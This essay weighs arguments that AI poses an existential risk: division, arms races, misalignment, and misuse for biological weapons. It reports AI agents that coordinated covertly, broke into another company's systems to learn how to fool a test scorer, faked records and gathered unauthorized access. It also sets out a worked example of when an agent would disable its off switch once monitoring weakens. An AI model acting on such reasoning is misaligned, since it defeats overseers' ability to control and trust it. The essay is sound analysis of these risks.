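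These answers support the claim that AI could do serious cumulative damage, but not the analogy to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up. They also don't explain why the collapse would be permanent. The accumulative hypothesis therefore needs more specific routes to catastrophe.

### War through misperception

Nuclear war is an obvious way division could lead to an existential catastrophe, because it could begin with a mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles.

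How seriously an officer should take such an alarm depends on how likely they thought an attack was before it sounded. Say the alarm is 100 times as likely to sound during an attack as at other times. An officer who thought the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 10,000 should raise it to about 1 percent. An officer who thought it was 1 in 100 should raise it to about 50 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same alarm, but the second is much closer to recommending a launch.

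AI could contribute by making people more suspicious going into a crisis. Fake videos might convince a government that its rival is preparing for war. They might also convince the public, which would make a leader who backs down look like a traitor. The leader might also consult an AI system that confirms the worst interpretation of events. Researchers have begun to test this last possibility.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the governments of eight imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

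In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the crises, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to give in. No model ever chose to surrender or withdraw, although they sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

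The deadline result is worrying because real nuclear crises are short. But a model playing a leader in a game has only the information the game provides, and nobody dies if it chooses badly. The models' training data also include many novels and strategy papers in which people use nuclear weapons. All three models were out of date by late 2026, and it isn't clear whether newer models would play differently.

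To show amplification, researchers also need to know what humans would have done. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on what to do but differed considerably in the individual actions they chose. Even an AI adviser that behaves roughly like a human expert could become dangerous if every government used the same model and it made the same mistake for all of them.

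None of these studies measured whether an AI adviser changes a human leader's decision, which is what matters while humans control the weapons. The survivors of a nuclear war would also have to fail to recover, perhaps because the war had destroyed the trust and institutions they needed to deal with a second disaster. That could happen, but it is another uncertain step between division and existential catastrophe.

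### A race that nobody can leave

The other route to catastrophe is through AI development itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen worry that the mere belief in an AI arms race could make countries less willing to cooperate, give developers a reason to skip safety precautions and put pressure on governments to build autonomous weapons. If the race produced an AI system that humans could not control, the result could be irreversible. The case that humanity could not recover is therefore much stronger here than for war, but it depends on the last step of the misalignment argument.

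Whether division is to blame for a race depends on the kind of race. In a simple model, two companies each choose to pause or race. Each company scores 3 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 0 if it pauses while the other races.

The outcome then depends on what a company gets by racing alone. If it gets 4, because the winner takes the market, racing is the better choice whatever the other company does. This is Schmachtenberger's multipolar trap. Both companies will race, even if they agree on every fact and trust each other's honesty, unless an enforceable agreement stops them.

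Racing alone may instead be worth only 2, because even the winner fears what it is building. A company that expects the other to pause with probability *p* then gets 3*p* on average by pausing and 1 + *p* by racing, so pausing is better whenever *p* is above one half. In this case distrust can cause the disaster, since two companies that would both prefer to pause will race if each expects the other to race. The fragmentation argument applies to races of this second kind.

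Events in September 2026 offer a partial test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised to match this. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

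On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord that called for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Four days earlier, the United States had announced a regular dialogue and an AI incident reporting channel with China, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing's statement left "super intelligence" out of the dialogue's name.

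These steps are more than most people would have expected from such bitter rivals, and they fit Jedlička's idea that fear of advanced AI can change its course before it arrives. But none of the September agreements committed anyone to developing AI more slowly. The companies promised to let others watch them, which helps because a company that can see its rival pausing has less reason to race. However, a promise that nobody can enforce does little to stop a company from racing if racing alone is worth 4.

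A company can also pause on its own, at least briefly. OpenAI paused the training of its latest models that same month, after incidents with its own agents, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). So the strongest version of the claim, that no party can ever leave the race, is false. But a leading company gives up much less by pausing for weeks than for years, and its pause is weak evidence of what a company that was falling behind would do.

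Competition seems to be a bigger obstacle to a longer pause than a loss of shared facts. Amodei and Altman publicly agreed about the danger but still headed rival companies that wanted to stay ahead. Disagreement played some part, since Zuckerberg was less convinced. But there is no evidence that AI use caused him to disagree, and the amplification argument requires that AI either did this or made agreement harder in some other way.

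### The argument from checkpoints

Many people find this too pessimistic because humans will have several chances to prevent a catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this reasoning as the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it access weapons of mass destruction and then fail to switch it off. According to the argument, humans can prevent the catastrophe because they could intervene at each of these points.

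Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, once asked whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in a 2023 essay that a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive because it would need them to supply its power and chips.

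Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are unreliable. A system much more intelligent than people could earn money in financial markets, obtain weapons by hacking, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. It might also already be running power grids and banks, so shutting it down would do great harm.

Swoboda and colleagues find the earliest checkpoint more promising, but it would work only if humans recognized that they were about to build something dangerous and cooperated to stop everyone from building it. New abilities in AI models have often surprised their developers, so experts may not agree in time. The researchers also point out that no leading company joined the six-month pause on the most powerful systems that an open letter called for in 2023.

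Opportunities for humans to intervene help only if people can agree to use them. A divided society may be unable to agree, and the same divisions may prevent it from stopping at any checkpoint.

If five checkpoints each have a 50 percent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all five fail about 3 percent of the time. Suppose instead that there is a 20 percent chance that society is too divided to act at any of them, and that otherwise each fails independently 37.5 percent of the time. Each checkpoint still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all five fail is about 21 percent, nearly seven times as high. Adding more checkpoints would hardly reduce it, because the 20 percent chance that society is too divided to act would remain.

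The fragmentation argument is probably most useful for explaining how division could undermine many separate safeguards at once, and why a long list of safeguards can be falsely reassuring.

Division does the most harm at checkpoints where a single holdout can defeat everyone else's efforts. Other checkpoints don't need a united humanity. A company can switch off its own system, and a government can keep AI away from its own missiles, without anyone else's agreement. Rivals can also agree on specific limits. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, although their governments agreed on little else.

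### When disagreement protects people

Divided societies have survived great dangers. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties and avoided nuclear war for four decades. They also cooperated in the campaign that eradicated smallpox. The Soviet Union supplied vaccine, and the United States provided money and expertise.

This record is reassuring, but less than it seems. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent each year, the world would have had about a 45 percent chance of avoiding one for 80 years (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45). People who lived through such a period would naturally credit their good sense, but luck might explain their survival just as well. Jedlička warns against this mistake when he mentions survivorship bias.

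Disagreement also makes a shared mistake less likely, as with the 101 independent voters. If every government had followed the same wrong policy on COVID-19, no country could have shown the others a better one.

The value of such diversity depends on the kind of danger. Suppose ten countries decide independently, each with a 20 percent chance of getting it wrong. If humanity survives as long as one of them gets it right, as when a single country keeps out a plague, the chance of disaster is about one in ten million. If one wrong decision dooms everyone, as when a country releases the plague or builds an AI system that nobody can control, the chance is 89 percent.

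## The misalignment argument

The best-known argument that AI threatens human existence centers on an AI system that nobody can control. The argument applies even in a united world, where a careful company could still lose control of a system it had trained.

The argument has four steps:

1. Training selects for certain behavior without fixing the aims behind it.
2. Resources and continued operation are useful for a great many aims, including harmless ones.
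3. A sufficiently capable system could get these things against people's wishes.
4. People might fail to correct it, and lose control for good.

### What training leaves open

Developers can measure a system's behavior but not its goals. Suppose one system tries to solve the problems in its training and another tries to get the highest score. As long as the grader marks correctly, both give the same answers and earn the same reward, so training does not favor one over the other. They behave differently only when a system can get a high score without a good solution.

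A system is reward hacking when it earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example from about a decade ago, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game earned points by hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to hit the same targets over and over and never finished the race.

Developers can penalize cheating, which works well if graders catch most of it. Suppose a correct answer and an undetected cheat each earn 1 point, and a detected cheat costs *c* points. If the grader misses one cheat in ten, cheating earns 0.1 − 0.9*c* on average, so a penalty above about 0.11 points makes the average negative. If the grader misses nine in ten, the penalty has to be more than 9 points. Penalties also teach a system to avoid the cheats that graders catch, and one way to do that is to cheat more subtly.

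The boat-racing agent had no plans beyond its game, so its reward hacking was very different from trying to gain power. It matters to the misalignment argument because it shows that a system can score extremely well on its developers' measure without doing what they wanted.

### Why different aims can lead to the same behavior

The next step relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final aims would find many of the same intermediate aims useful. For example, an agent whose only aim is to translate a huge archive might have a 90 percent chance of finishing if it keeps running, but face a 20 percent chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its overall chance of finishing would then be 72 percent, and it could raise this to 90 percent by disabling the off switch. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that wanted to cure a disease or make money.

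Disabling the switch is risky if the operators are watching. Suppose they notice the attempt with probability *d*, and always shut the agent down when they do. The attempt gives the agent a 0.9(1 − *d*) chance of finishing, which is better than 72 percent only if *d* is below 20 percent. An agent whose only goal was to finish its archive would leave the switch alone while *d* was above 20 percent, and disable the switch once it could hide the attempt well enough to bring *d* below that. The operators could therefore infer little about its later behavior from its good behavior under close supervision.

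The example assumes that the agent doesn't care at all about obeying its operators. Developers try hard to train systems to care about this, and a system that cared enough would leave the switch alone even if nobody was watching. Instrumental convergence explains why a mistake in a system's aims could be dangerous, but it doesn't show that there will be one.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most aims favor gaining power. One well-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, builds on the idea that power keeps options open. Suppose an agent must choose between a corridor that leads to one room and a corridor that leads to three. If its aims rank the four rooms at random, its favorite room is down the second corridor 75 percent of the time. Shutdown is like the corridor with one room, because it leaves few options. But *What power-seeking theorems do not show*,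 by the philosopher David Thorstad, sets out five challenges for such theorems. One obvious difficulty is that developers don't choose aims at random, so what holds for most possible aims may not hold for the ones training produces.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, split the argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at something that brings power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make plans and model the world well enough to represent how power would affect those plans.

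| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
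| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought humanity might well recover even after a trillion dollars' worth of damage, which he compared to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Frightening failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. But he also explained that this could go wrong if AI improved too quickly for people to learn from each failure, or if competition put anyone who paid for a safer system at a disadvantage. A system with long-term aims might also behave well for years, until open defiance was worth the risk. That would make it unlike most accidents, such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't spread deliberately.

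He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", because predictions this specific usually turn out wrong and because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. His 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* explains that his original estimate of a 5 percent chance of catastrophe had soon struck him as odd. Combined with his 65 percent chance of such systems by 2070, it implied that once they existed, he would be about 92 percent confident that things would turn out fine. When he imagined facing machines that were better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than that.

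Carlsmith had no new experiment to cite, and fear can be a poor guide. He gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who will think a crash much more likely once on the plane but shouldn't change their estimate in advance just because they expect that reaction. He decided to trust his future self anyway, because he would know more by then.

The same essay also warns against extremely low estimates. Thorstad once suggested a probability of 0.00002 percent, or one in five million, though he later called even that too generous and doubted that such estimates made sense. Anyone who holds the one-in-five-million estimate should be at least 99.99 percent sure of never seeing evidence that would raise it to 0.2 percent, and few people can be that sure about what they will learn.

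### The dispute over multiplying

Nate Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent, and he thought even this was probably too low. Little of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's comes from how soon they expected powerful AI. If Carlsmith had started with 85 percent instead of 65 and changed nothing else, he would have reached only 6.7 percent. They mainly disagree about whether developers can get a system's aims right and whether people could recover if developers failed.

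Soares also objected to the method because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, which makes an argument look weaker the more premises it has. Someone who gives every premise 50 percent will get 12.5 percent from three premises and 1.6 percent from six, whatever the subject. The same method can also make survival look unlikely. If humanity needs three things in order to survive and each is given 50 percent, the chance of survival is 12.5 percent. Soares's circle calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

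Carlsmith replied that some predictions do need several things to happen. If someone says you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. Stating an argument in fewer premises can hide how much it assumes. He also thought humanity might survive without every item on a list like Soares's, for example if AI came soon but its aims turned out to be easy to get right. But he accepted that his own figure was a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises was false. He suggested adding a percentage point or two to account for this.

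Nuño Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, makes a related point about estimating risk by breaking an argument into steps. When this gives a low estimate, critics tend to conclude that the method is biased, but the estimate may be low because the danger really requires several steps. Sempere would give some weight to both explanations. He also notes that a model should treat a big catastrophe caused by AI and human extinction as separate events.

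Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes full account of the earlier premises, which is hard to do. To judge Carlsmith's fifth premise, readers have to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. In such a world, safe systems have proved much harder to build, and people have probably ignored several warnings. Forty percent may seem reasonable to readers who are still picturing today's world, when it would seem low to them if they pictured that one in detail.

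Carlsmith was also unsure whether there would be strong incentives to build AI agents that make and carry out plans. There clearly are, because companies now sell them. If his first two premises were certain and the other four probabilities stayed the same, the product would be 9.9 percent. Someone making the estimate today might change those four too, in either direction, so this figure isn't a forecast.

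### The case for near-certainty

Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky make the most pessimistic version of the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that superintelligence, a system better than humans at almost every mental task, will almost certainly kill everybody if anyone builds it with methods like today's.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food and had children, yet their descendants invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Training might likewise produce aims that lead a system to act as its developers intended at first, but very differently once it has more options. A superintelligence with such aims could threaten people without hating them, because it might compete with them for land and energy or act to stop them from building a rival. They also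 think that methods that work on weaker systems will probably fail on the first system able to defeat humanity, and that nobody would then be able to try again.

These claims aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5 percent, which allowed for the chance that nobody builds such systems by 2070. If somebody does, his original numbers imply a risk of about 8 percent, and his revised estimate implies at least 15 percent. Both are still far from near-certainty, though his definition also covers systems well short of superintelligence.

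Much of the remaining disagreement is about what will happen in practice. Carlsmith expects a series of increasingly severe failures, which people may learn from. In his exchange with Soares, he also said that evolution is weak evidence about what happens when developers know about the problem and are trying to avoid it. Developers can test a system, notice strange aims and change the training, a process with no equivalent in natural selection.

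Near-certainty is hard to reach because it requires every source of hope to fail. As with the checkpoints, that is much less likely if the failures are independent. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the failures would share a cause, because a mind much better than ours would find a way around any safeguard we thought of. This answer is coherent, but it depends almost entirely on the claim that superintelligence will arrive before anyone learns to control its aims. A reader of the Soares exchange could see why such claims might be true, but not how anyone could be more than 95 percent sure of them when the concepts were so unclear.

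### The Hugging Face incident

When these people were writing, most of the evidence came from games and staged tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

OpenAI was testing several models on a set of 898 hacking exercises, with weaker safeguards than its products have. In each exercise, an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. The set included 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were impossible.

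The company meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave one another messages. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

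Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the hidden strings, but they had also read a public paper about the test and inferred from it that the scorer would check *how* they got each string. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings, and the attack did nothing for their scores. People had at first thought the agents were looking for answers, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had wanted to pass the test and hadn't been explicitly hacking.

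OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident, but it also describes the agents' attempts to work out what the scorer would accept. In both accounts, the attack came from an effort to pass a test by unauthorized means.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning these models write out before they act. In them, agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, so it was not simply a misunderstanding. Of the 533 agents already on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon took part. A few refused, including one that described the activity as "clearly unethical".

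The incident is strong evidence that training can reward behavior developers don't want. OpenAI found that complicated cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training then reinforced it. This is the company's own analysis, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behavior arose. It is less clear that the model had a fixed aim of its own. When OpenAI repeated the exercises with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A habit that depends so much on the setting may be easier to control than a hidden plan, as long as nobody runs the model without those protections.

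This case partly supports instrumental convergence. Some agents stopped working on their own exercises and collected passwords, access and information that the group might use later. But they showed little interest in their own survival. To give the others information, many volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, and some crashed their own runs.

As for capability, the agents found previously unknown security flaws and gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. That is alarming, but neither report gives evidence of damage anywhere near Carlsmith's trillion dollars, let alone of humanity losing control. The agents also faked parts of their records in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and wherever agents wrote down a reason, it was to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. The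 investigators didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also relied heavily on AI to read the enormous transcripts, so they may have missed things.

People did correct the problem, but late. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report dates the start of the behavior to more than two months before the breach, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company failed to act on several signs. According to OpenAI, in late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and getting unauthorized internet access. The people who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how significant this was, so they repaired the system and let the tests resume. Monitoring software that OpenAI already used elsewhere would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running on these tests.

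An alert on July 19 finally led to an investigation, and by the next day OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack. The company locked away the main model, delayed training runs and made monitoring compulsory for its more capable models. Responders are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

This happened partly because staff at a single company didn't share information, even though they had every reason to cooperate. AI use didn't cause that failure, so the incident doesn't support the amplification argument. But it does suggest that correcting a misaligned system depends as much on ordinary organization as on technical skill. It doesn't show what would happen in the hardest case, where a system tries to prevent people from correcting it.

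### Other evidence from 2025 and 2026

This has happened to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes breaches by three Anthropic models in tests dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed them on July 30 and a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

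Anthropic had configured the tests wrongly, which makes the breaches harder to interpret. A model that attacks a real company because it mistakes the company for part of the exercise may still have exactly the aims its developers wanted. The breaches are therefore better evidence about capability and careless testing than about misaligned aims. They are also relevant to correction, since months passed between the earliest breach and the disclosure.

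GPT-6.1 Astra offers clearer evidence about aims, or at least about obedience. OpenAI shelved its planned October release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The problem persisted in a new model after OpenAI had said it was working on it, which suggests that it is hard to train away. On the other hand, the tests found the problem before the public got the model, and OpenAI gave up a release because of it. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many such problems, as it did here. But testing can't rule out that a system behaves well only while being tested.

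Companies also publish risk ratings, often in the system cards that accompany new models, and most of these rate what a model could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's scale and one that none of its earlier models had reached. This rating is relevant to whether a system could act against people's wishes, but doesn't measure whether it would.

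Anthropic has tried to answer that second question too. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, it judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not negligible, partly because the model probably couldn't carry out complicated sabotage without anyone noticing. That reason gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it is rating its own product, so outside reviews matter.

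### AI as a normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but stayed under human control. They reject the view that AI is something like a new species. They expect AI's effects to take decades, because people and organizations adopt new technology slowly. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

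Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Hospitals, for example, have good reason to be careful after a widely used tool for predicting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases, although it had done well in its developer's own tests. If they are right, people will have time to discover how AI systems fail before trusting them with anything vital. They also consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

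The main model in the July attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI had never released, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories did nothing to contain it. This counts against part of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which argues that AI's risks come primarily from deployment rather than development, and that the speed of technical progress therefore matters less than it seems.

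The incident fits other parts of the essay better. OpenAI responded with stronger isolation, more monitoring and clearer rules about who can stop a test, which is how engineers have responded to accidents with other technologies. If such measures keep working as AI improves, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about what matters most. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that they work only until a system is capable enough to defeat them, and we can't tell from the incident which pair is right.

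### LeCun on language models and the will to dominate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has two objections. First, he thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports. If he is right, the danger may be further away than people at the leading companies believe.

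The misalignment argument wouldn't disappear, though, because it is about capable systems that plan, however people build them, and LeCun himself wants to replace language models with systems that plan using a model of the world. An AI also doesn't have to match humans at everything to do harm. The agents in July were language models that judged their own situation poorly, but they were good enough at hacking to do harm.

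LeCun's other objection, made with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in 2019, is that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and machines didn't. This is a good reply to the fear of vengeful robots, but it doesn't answer instrumental convergence. The agent translating its archive has no desire to dominate anyone and still has a reason to disable its off switch. LeCun could reply that developers will build in obedience, but it is disputed whether they can do so reliably.

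### El Louadi's missing phenomena

In late 2025, El Louadi compared the predictions of Yudkowsky and Soares with what AI had done since 2023, and found no sustained self-improvement by AI, no "autonomous strategic awareness" and no misalignment that was both lethal and impossible to fix, all of which the predictions required. El Louadi also argued that talk of extinction mainly distracts people from the power of technology companies, but that wouldn't affect whether the danger is real.

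The findings about AI itself already need revising. AI now speeds up AI research, as METR's researchers found at Anthropic, but not yet in the self-sustaining way El Louadi had in mind.

Strategic awareness is harder to judge. The agents in July reasoned about how their test worked, divided up the work and looked for access that might be useful later, without anyone telling them to. They were also badly wrong about the scorer and sometimes got in one another's way. The message board is evidence that AI systems have some strategic awareness, but it fell far short of a plan to take power from humanity.

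Nobody has seen lethal, unfixable misalignment, but nobody would be left to report it if it happened on the scale that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, so it is more useful to watch whether milder failures become more or less serious as models improve. In 2025 the most famous examples were models that resorted to blackmail in staged tests. By the following summer, agents had broken into real companies. Better hacking skills explain some of that change, since the same fault does more damage in a more capable system.

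## The misuse argument

Suppose developers solved the problem of misalignment and every AI system did what its user asked. Some users would still want to kill people. The misuse argument is about them, and in its usual form it has four steps:

1. AI lowers the skill that a person needs to kill a very large number of people.
2. More people can therefore attempt it.
3. Some of them will.
4. Defences have to stop every attempt, and eventually one gets through.

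These four steps lead to a mass killing. An existential catastrophe requires a fifth step, in which the attack kills everyone or leaves survivors who can never recover.

### How small chances add up

Attacks with biological weapons have been very rare. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that this is because most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the expertise and resources. Dario Amodei fears that AI will bring motive and skill together. In an essay quoted in the article, he wrote that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

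Biosecurity researchers often mention Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Aum also tried to make biological weapons. It had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but those weapons killed nobody. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, says in TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that a lack of the right expertise was a major reason past attempts like this failed.

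If AI supplies that expertise, the danger could grow even if nobody becomes more violent. Suppose each person with the necessary skill has a probability *p* of carrying out a mass-casualty attack in any given year, independently of the others. With *N* such people, the chance of at least one attack in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*NT*). If *p* is one in a million, the results are:

| People with the skill | Chance of an attack in one year | Chance in ten years |
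|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | more than 99.99% |

But *p* is the chance that a capable person tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If one in 100,000 tries each year and defences stop nine attempts in ten, *p* is one in a million. Defences that stopped 99 attempts in 100 would cut *p* tenfold, cancelling out a tenfold rise in the number of capable people. The argument therefore holds only if skill spreads faster than defences improve.

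The lack of past attacks puts only a loose upper limit on *p*. Suppose 10,000 people have had the skill for 30 years and none of them has used it this way. Those 300,000 person-years without an attack rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only values of *p* above about one in 100,000. The record is consistent with *p* being at that limit or far lower, such as one in 100 million. If a million people then gained the skill, the world could expect ten attacks a year at the higher value and one a century at the lower.

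People who gain the skill through AI might also differ from those who have it now. Someone who trains for years as a virologist usually has a career to lose and colleagues who would notice odd behavior, while someone who learns from an AI because they want to attack has neither.

### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can at least measure whether AI lowers the skill required. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with other researchers, has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. TIME reported in April 2025 that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives 55 to 61 percent for the latest models a year later, but only 28 percent for biology novices who took the test with a model's help. So an untrained person using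 a model can apparently do much worse than the model alone.

A written test also can't show how well someone works in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have language models as well as the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

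The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62.

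*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". The result supports little more than that. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, and they chose the number of participants accordingly. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

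Real attackers would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, join the separate steps into one project and avoid the police, all of which the trial left out. In other ways the trial was harder than real life, because participants couldn't work in teams or study at home and had only four hours of training in using the models.

A larger trial of the same kind would still not measure whether AI leads more people to attempt attacks. The researchers recruited people to attempt the tasks, so they could only measure how much AI helped those who tried. If AI only made existing attackers 1.4 times as likely to succeed, successful attacks would rise by 40 percent. That is far less than the increases in the table above, which come from people who would never otherwise have attempted an attack.

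### Whether hands-on skill is a lasting barrier

Biologists who doubt the misuse argument often point to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by doing experiments and can't easily write down. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, makes this point in the Hindustan Times article. Someone whose experiment fails has to work out why, and can't learn that from a textbook. Participants in the trial seem to have felt this too, since both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch somebody do the work, as more helpful than any single language model.

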